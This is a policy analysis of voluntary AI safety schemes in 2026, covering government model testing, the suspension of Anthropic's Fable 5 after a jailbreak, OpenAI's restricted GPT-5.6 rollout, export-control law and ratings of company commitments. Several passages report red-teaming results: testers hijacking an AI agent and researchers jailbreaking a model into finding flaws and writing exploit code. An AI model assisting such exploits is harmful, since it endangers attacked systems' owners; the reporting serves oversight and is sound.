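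There is good evidence that large companies know more about the framework, since officials showed it only to a selected group. Semafor reported concern in the industry that other companies might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. For example, a start-up with six months of funding can't promise customers a launch date if it doesn't know when the 30 days begin.

The evidence that this knowledge wins business is much weaker. Customers would have to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Developers of open models told Nolan that they feared this, but they did not point to a customer who had switched. The secrecy may make the review less useful in advertising, since a customer such as a hospital cannot find out what the government tested.

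Some of the framework's burdens fall on the leading companies. Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, as well as developers of open models, which would spare them the 30-day wait and the limits on model access. Nolan reported a view that this exclusion could help companies trying to catch up. If a leader waits a month for review while a follower releases immediately, the follower closes the gap by up to a month.

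The secrecy gives the invited companies an advantage in planning, but no one has yet shown that it gives them an advantage in the market. That could change if government agencies, insurers or big companies began to require reviewed models.

Publishing the framework would remove much of the planning advantage and could be done without revealing the tests. De Mooy compared the framework to American export controls, under which the government has for decades published technical limits, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Publication would do less about early access, because only a developer with a covered frontier model can offer it.

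### Costs of joining and the value of the tests

The most obvious drawback of joining is delay. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could delay customers' access to new capabilities. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 about three months after the original. At that pace, a full 30-day review would take up about a third of the time between models. The delay would be shorter if the company prepared the launch during the review.

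Joining also means handing an unreleased product to several government agencies. Ropes & Gray noted that companies still had to negotiate how the government would protect their trade secrets. If a company reports a flaw to the clearinghouse and a customer later sues, a court might order the company to produce the report, which the customer could use to show that the company knew about the flaw. A foreign developer that gives a model to an American intelligence agency could also get into trouble with its own government.

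BGR reported a fear in the industry that a voluntary system will later become mandatory. A company that joins helps officials build the tests and procedures that a mandatory system would need.

Some companies appear to think the testing itself is useful enough to outweigh these drawbacks. In 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had got past the company's protections by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that takes control of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it.

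Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports a similar benefit. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and their findings helped the company strengthen its tools against misuse. Anthropic credited the governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence and how attackers operate. In its own account, published under the name AI Security Institute, UK AISI says the work is meant to teach governments about AI's risks and help developers improve their security.

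NIST (2025) also said that the tests had led to concrete improvements at both companies. All of these accounts come from participants with a reason to praise the partnership. Even so, OpenAI admitted that outsiders had broken its security, which companies do not usually publicize, and the repair was a definite result.

In the invented example, useful testing can change a company's decision. Suppose government testers find a flaw that would have cost the company 15 if a criminal had found it first. The net cost of joining falls from 20 to 5. A company facing only a 15% chance of a law would then expect to pay 10 by joining and 15 by staying out, so it would join.

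## Can a company say no?

A company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme has to consider what the government might do if it refuses. The events of 2026 suggest that companies can decline a public pledge with few consequences, but are much less free to refuse when officials ask them to hold back a particular model. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another, and pressed Meta to submit its models for testing. It used legal power only against Anthropic, but OpenAI and Meta had to respond to its requests while Anthropic's models were offline.

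### How the government took Anthropic's models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI and private testers had taken part in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's safeguards before the launch.

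Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

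Lutnick relied on export-control law, citing a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he said he feared users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

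*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened before the letter. David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Every model Anthropic later tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

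According to Sacks, Anthropic lost its two best products after refusing an informal request, while Anthropic says the government recalled them over a minor problem. Neither account suggests that officials were punishing the company for staying out of a voluntary scheme. Anthropic had been in the government's testing programme since 2024, but its membership did not prevent the recall.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected publicly, arguing that the same standard, applied to every developer, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In the same statement, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was set out in statute, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

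The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By De Mooy's count, the shutdown lasted 19 days.

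Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that, as conditions for lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for government research. It made these promises, which resemble those in any voluntary scheme, while it was negotiating the return of its best products. Some probably reflect its real views,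 since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but an outsider can't tell which ones it would have made without the order.

### Why OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked but did not order OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

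OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said only that the company had told the government which companies were participating. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. If officials could remove a name this way, they had a veto over OpenAI's customers.

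The reports mention no legal power behind the request. The framework Trump had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because this would keep the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Sam Altman wrote that the process was not quite "optimal".

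OpenAI said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected that refusing would make the wider release slower or less certain. It also had its own reason to be careful. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework, but the company acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. It might have released the model in stages anyway, though perhaps without officials reviewing who got access.

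The general release followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one. A hypothetical example shows how Anthropic's experience could have affected OpenAI's decision. Suppose a company loses 1 unit for each day of limited release, so it loses 14 by agreeing to a two-week delay. If it refuses and the government does nothing, it loses nothing. If the government responds by shutting the model down for 19 days, the company loses 3 units a day because customers already depend on the model, for a total of 57. It should agree if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about 25% (14 divided by 57). A developer could reasonably have put that chance close to zero before 12 June, but this would have been harder two weeks later, with a rival's models still offline.

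### How officials pressed Meta

The government's request that Meta accept testing became public on 23 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Officials had made the request in confidential emails, and Reuters relayed an account from four people familiar with it. Quartz reported that Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

The request came with no reported deadline or threat, and Meta said it hoped to sign. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) suggested that Meta hesitated because it was investing heavily in models whose designs it wanted to keep private, and because a recent breach had put some of its training secrets at risk.

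The Next Web described the standoff as "one of pressure rather than penalty", but said the order against Anthropic made the invitation to Meta look less like a courtesy. That is a reasonable inference, although nobody has reported that officials mentioned Anthropic in the emails. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July without announcing an agreement, and the government does not appear to have restricted the release.

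### What export controls allow

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It found no precedent for a letter as broad as the one Anthropic received, which covered every foreign national in the world.

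The main legal question is whether using a model counts as receiving the technology. If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department said in its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

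One of the government's two possible replies is that a model's answers could transfer some of its technology. A foreign company could send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules on deemed exports exclude a program's finished version, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

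The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as working code for a cyber-attack. Rozenshtein thought this could be argued and considered the legal framework for the order plausible. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their answers to harmless questions.

Procedural requirements could also limit the power. In an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House asked whether the department had skipped an interagency and public notice process that they said the law required. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed, according to S&P Global (2026).

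The Constitution may also limit what the government can require of a company. The digital rights group EFF points to its 1990s court cases against export controls on encryption software. Those cases helped establish that code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

No court has decided how these limits apply to Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. The department could therefore use the same legal theory against another developer, and that developer would have to obey while it argued in court.

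### How procurement can become pressure

A government can put pressure on a supplier by refusing to buy from it or by telling other suppliers not to use its products. In early 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told other suppliers not to use Anthropic's products. The dispute was over how the department could use Claude, not over a voluntary security standard. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

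When Anthropic would not give way, the department declared it a supply-chain risk. The label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. This is much harsher than cancelling a purchase. An aircraft manufacturer that uses Claude to write software for a military jet has to find another model, even if it is happy with Claude. At a court hearing in May, Anthropic's side argued that the department could have declined to buy the product instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

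The department had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to fight the designations in two courts. In its filing with the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) noted that a California judge had temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to pause the other. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during an active conflict.

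In late August, the California judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it and had denied it a fair process before acting. Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still challenging the other designation in Washington. The ruling limits how the government can use procurement to punish companies, but it came about six months after the dispute began. A smaller developer that depended on defence customers might have given in long before then.

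### What the Defense Production Act could add

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used that second power in 2023 to make AI developers report the results of safety tests, a requirement that President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

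De Mooy argued that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models under the June 2026 order unless it invokes this Act. Even then, its authority would be uncertain. Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and an order to deliver an unreleased model for testing would stretch that purpose. An order to delay a release would fit the Act even less well, because it would keep a product from customers instead of speeding up its supply.

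During the Department of War dispute, officials also raised the possibility of using the Act against Anthropic. The California judge thought this contradicted the supply-chain label, because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label treated the company as a threat to it.

### How free is the choice?

Some critics think the schemes are voluntary only in form. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Roytburg and Nolan's publication that the government was creating a "backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the system "informal" licensing without consistent rules. De Mooy thought developers had probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

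The events of June support much of this view. OpenAI accepted a process it openly disliked, and Anthropic had to promise cooperation on future models to get its current ones back. Neither company could consult published criteria for what would make a model too dangerous to release, or appeal to an independent body under the emerging framework.

The June order, which might seem the strongest evidence that a company can say no, did not rule out licensing under other laws. In it, Trump ruled out using the order's frontier-model provisions to create compulsory licensing. The White House also said in a social media post, quoted by King & Spalding, that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. But ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

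Companies' refusals are better evidence that they have a choice. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the 2026 accord, and neither appears to have been penalized. Meta still had no testing agreement after its main rivals had signed theirs, and it had earlier rejected the EU code. Ropes & Gray warned that companies outside the June framework might face informal pressure or damage to their reputations, which is a much smaller threat than losing a product.

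However, the government lost little from these refusals. Microsoft had already agreed to CAISI testing, and the accord gave officials no new access to models. Microsoft and Amazon gave no public reasons for not joining, so they did not openly defy anyone. The closest example of a company refusing a request about a specific model is Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix or withdraw Fable 5, which ended in a compulsory order.

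The government may have treated Anthropic as a special case. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting in court. If politics explains the order, a developer on better terms with the administration may have more freedom to refuse. But that freedom would depend on staying on good terms, because no published technical standard sets out how to avoid the same treatment.

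All of this makes a company's decision to join a scheme weak evidence that it approves. OpenAI cooperated with the GPT-5.6 process, and outsiders know that it did not approve only because it said so. Other companies may be less willing to speak up, since a judge has found that the government retaliated against Anthropic. Criticism from a company that joins is more informative than praise, because the company has less to gain from criticizing.

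## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

As far as outsiders can tell, companies have only partly kept their commitments. The largest developers have published evidence that they kept most of their 2023 promises to the White House, but they have said little about how they protect model weights. All eight companies covered here have published the safety framework they promised at the Seoul summit, but eight of the 20 signatories had not done so by late 2025. Reviewers found the published frameworks too vague to show whether a company is following its own rules.

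### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the fullest assessment of the White House commitments, applying their 30 yes-or-no indicators to all 16 signatories. The three indicators for red-teaming, for example, are whether a company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover all the dangers the White House listed.

A company earned a point only if it had published evidence itself by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest, and blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

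The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Nvidia 50%. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. xAI never made these commitments, so it has no score.

The results varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
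|---|---|
| Watermarks and records of origin | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Bounties for finding weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The average score for watermarking is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the eight companies that did not make models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result in the table. Nvidia received four of its 15 points because it had nothing to watermark. It earned the other 11 on the remaining 26 indicators, a score of 42%.

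Companies did best on commitments that also helped sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had found a similar pattern in 2024, when she asked the first seven signatories what they had done and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing and public reporting.

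### The promise to protect model weights

Companies scored lowest on the promise that matters most for security in the narrow sense. Wang and colleagues split this promise into three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. They earned eight (17%), and 11 of the companies earned none. In the table, "yes" means the researchers found public evidence.

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Programme against insider threats | Access only for staff who need it | Points |
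|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0 |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | 0 |
| Nine other signatories | No | No | No | 0 |

The paper also reports an average of 22.9%, which includes all three points for Palantir by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier model developer. The lower average is a better guide to disclosure because it counts only evidence that companies had published.

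A "no" can depend on how a company worded a document. Anthropic missed the third point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that these tools restricted access to the weights. Meta scored zero, but it had published the weights of its leading models and so had fewer secrets to guard.

### What the study cannot show

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Google got no point for sharing information with governments, yet Fortune reported in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) that Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate. If Google did so before the end of 2024, it had probably done some of what it promised without getting credit.

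A high score can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

Secrecy about how a company protects its model weights can also be sensible, because a full description of its defences would help a thief. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. However, at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is evidently possible. A developer can say that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining which behaviour triggers an alarm.

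The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge, because it has no comparison group of developers that did not sign. A company with an established red team would have scored well anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the difference reflects which companies signed early rather than the effect of signing.

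The researchers do not appear to have updated their scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, still cites the 2025 study. Some scores would probably be higher today. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government through their CAISI testing agreements, and Google and Microsoft have had such agreements only since May 2026. If each gained that point and nothing else changed, Google's score would rise to 80% and Microsoft's to 76.7%.

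### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish its safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories soon after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, reports that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The watchdog's press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Meta and xAI among the ten that had not fully met the commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

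Some counts use 20 signatories instead of 16 because they include Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, which all joined three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). In March 2025, 12 companies had a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. The 12 included all eight companies covered here, though xAI had published only a draft.

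The list had the same 12 names in December 2025. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the promise and notes that they include every Chinese signatory.

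At least two of the eight had still not published a framework by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none from Mistral or from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it may have sent a framework to EU officials, but at Seoul it promised to publish one.

Some evidence suggests that the Seoul deadline changed what companies did. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025 and that more than half of these appeared that year. METR had already listed 12 in March, so most of the frameworks seem to have come out within about three months, around the Paris summit. Some companies would surely have written one eventually without the deadline, but it is unlikely that so many would have done so in such a short time.

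Governments did little to follow up. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British security think tank RUSI, says that the organisers in Paris left the promised frameworks out of the programme. A company that had missed the deadline did not have to explain itself to the governments it had promised.

xAI then missed a date that it had set for itself. It had said it would finish its framework by 10 May 2025, and The Midas Project noticed when the day passed without one, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The company published the final version later that year.

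### What reviewers found in the frameworks

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much the 12 frameworks promised by comparing them with practice in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

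The assessment used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider", because a company that only promises to consider a step can skip it without breaking its commitment.

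The scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18%, and Nvidia and xAI 16%.

These figures are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard. The other industries also had decades to develop their methods. As a fairer target, the researchers calculated that a company matching the best score any company had achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Much of what the frameworks lack is therefore something another AI company has already agreed to do.

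Risk tolerance, meaning how much danger a company is prepared to accept, was one of the weakest areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining it, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that poses a "severe" cyber risk, then finds that its new model can break into one in five well-defended networks. If the company releases the model and says the risk isn't severe, outsiders can't show that it has broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to tell whether companies have kept such vague commitments.

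The frameworks also provided for little oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, a senior person who challenges decisions about risk. The 2026 accord requires internal teams and outside auditors, so the companies that signed it have since promised to fill part of this gap.

The group of criteria most relevant to security is risk treatment, which includes protecting models from theft and misuse. Anthropic scored 41% on it, OpenAI 38%, Microsoft 28%, Google DeepMind 27%, Amazon 23%, Meta 20%, Nvidia 14% and xAI 5%.

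Like Wang and colleagues, the SaferAI researchers judged companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company can outscore a careful one by writing a better framework. They gave the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The researchers also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. For Anthropic, they scored the May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

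### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat competitors on industry tests by "meaningful margins". The company did not publish details of safety tests for more than a month, according to TIME.

Critics began complaining within weeks. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that Google had promised such reports in the 2023 commitments and again under the G7 code. Fortune also asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, but Google did not answer that question in its statement.

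In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter was published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The parliamentarians called the delay a "failure to honour" what Google had agreed to at Seoul. They also objected that the first model card was "minimal", with no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that the company would not confirm whether government testers had taken part. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated their commitments as optional.

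Google DeepMind rejected the accusation. It told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It also said that UK AISI and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5. The company did not say in that statement when UK AISI had tested the model, which matters because a test after the launch cannot influence the decision to release.

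Both sides could cite the wording of the commitments. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the breach, because people could use the model before they could read about its tests. But the Seoul commitments set a deadline only for publishing the framework, not for reporting on each new model. Google had also first released the model as a preview, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2023 commitments specified whether a preview counts as a release.

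Google's case is weaker when judged by the purpose of the promises. A report on a model's dangers is most useful when people start using the model, and calling the release a preview does not reduce the dangers. The 2023 commitments almost certainly applied, because both the July and September wordings cover a model that beats its competitors. The EU code, which appeared later, also allows less time for a full report to officials than Google took to inform the public.

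Public pressure also worked slowly in this dispute. Google left the question about UK AISI open in April and answered it in a statement in August, when customers had already been using the model for five months.

### The 2026 ratings

The most recent broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the index twice a year, partly to pressure companies through their reputations. The July edition covers nine developers, including five of the eight companies discussed here, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia.

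Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A (worth 4) to F (worth 0). The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta received a D+ (1.32) and xAI an F (0.65). Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had moved from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

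The grades varied widely by area. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance. No company did better than a D+ for "existential safety", meaning plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. In risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-.

A low overall grade does not necessarily mean a company broke a promise to a government. The experts considered matters the voluntary schemes barely mention, such as military contracts, and none of the six areas is devoted to protecting model weights. They also checked whether companies had kept their own earlier pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with their finding that four of the leading developers had weakened some of those pledges.

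The index also uses no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so it misses the dispute over Fable 5, the 2026 accord and anything companies have done to prepare for the December deadlines.

### Where the ratings agree

| Company | Wang and colleagues: 2023 commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: overall practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
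| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in every column. xAI is last or joint last among these companies wherever it has a score. The three groups of reviewers used different criteria and looked at different periods, so a single unusual method is unlikely to have produced this order.

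The main disagreement is over Google and Meta. Google is well ahead in two columns, but Meta is one point ahead on safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also counted work outside the framework, including research and reports on individual models.

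OpenAI's 83% and 33% are compatible because they measure different things. Reviewers based the first on whether the company had published evidence of doing what it promised in 2023, and the second on whether its framework would satisfy an expert used to nuclear power or aviation. A company can almost fully meet a modest commitment and still fall far short of what a more dangerous technology might need.

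The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three groups relied heavily on what companies chose to publish. None of them inspected a data centre or tested security by trying to steal a model. Ten of the institute's 37 indicators directly measure information sharing. A developer that writes long reports will tend to do well in all three ratings, even if a competitor that publishes less guards its model weights better.

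## Does joining make a company's own safety claims more believable?

Joining a voluntary scheme makes a company's safety claims more believable if careless companies are less willing to join than careful ones, or if membership makes companies more careful. The public pledges that AI companies have signed do little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because nearly every large developer signed them. Research on other industries has found little sign that membership by itself improves conduct. The main exception is American nuclear power, where experts from other companies inspected each plant and a regulator could shut it down.

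### When a signature is evidence

If 100 of 200 AI companies are careful about safety and the rest are careless, a customer who cannot tell them apart should give any one of them a 50% chance of being careful.

The government then offers a pledge that requires almost nothing of the companies that sign it. Ninety-five of the careful companies and 90 of the careless ones sign. Careful companies make up 51% of the 185 signatories, so the customer learns almost nothing from a signature.

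Now suppose joining requires a demanding audit. Ninety careful companies join because they expect to do well, but only 20 careless ones join, so 82% of the 110 members are careful.

A scheme can also attract more careless companies than careful ones, because careless companies may have more to gain from looking respectable. If, say, 80 careless companies joined and only 60 careful ones, membership would be weak evidence that a company is careless.

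| Invented scheme | Careful companies that join | Careless companies that join | Chance that a member is careful | Chance that a non-member is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Demanding audit | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Badge that attracts careless companies | 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two joining rates. In the audit example, careful companies are 4.5 times as likely to join as careless ones, so even odds that a company is careful become 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, if it joins. For a more suspicious customer who assumed that 20% of companies were careful, the same audit would raise a member's chance of being careful to 53%.

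Staying out of the easy pledge is more informative than signing it, because the chance that a company is careful falls from 50% to 33% if it stays out. But that holds only if companies stay out because they are careless. Meta said it refused the EU code because of legal uncertainty, and Microsoft and Amazon gave no reason for staying out of the 2026 accord, so these decisions don't show that the companies are careless.

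All eight companies covered here made the Seoul commitments, so a customer cannot use them to choose between the companies. More demanding schemes have not distinguished the companies very well either. xAI has a CAISI agreement and signed the safety chapter of the EU code, yet reviewers have ranked it last or joint last among these companies whenever they rated it.

Government pressure to join weakens the signal further. If officials pushed reluctant companies to join, and 80 careless ones accepted the audit instead of 20, a member's chance of being careful would fall from 82% to 53%. The audit might still reveal which members were careless, but customers would have to see the results.

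### The chemical industry's pledge

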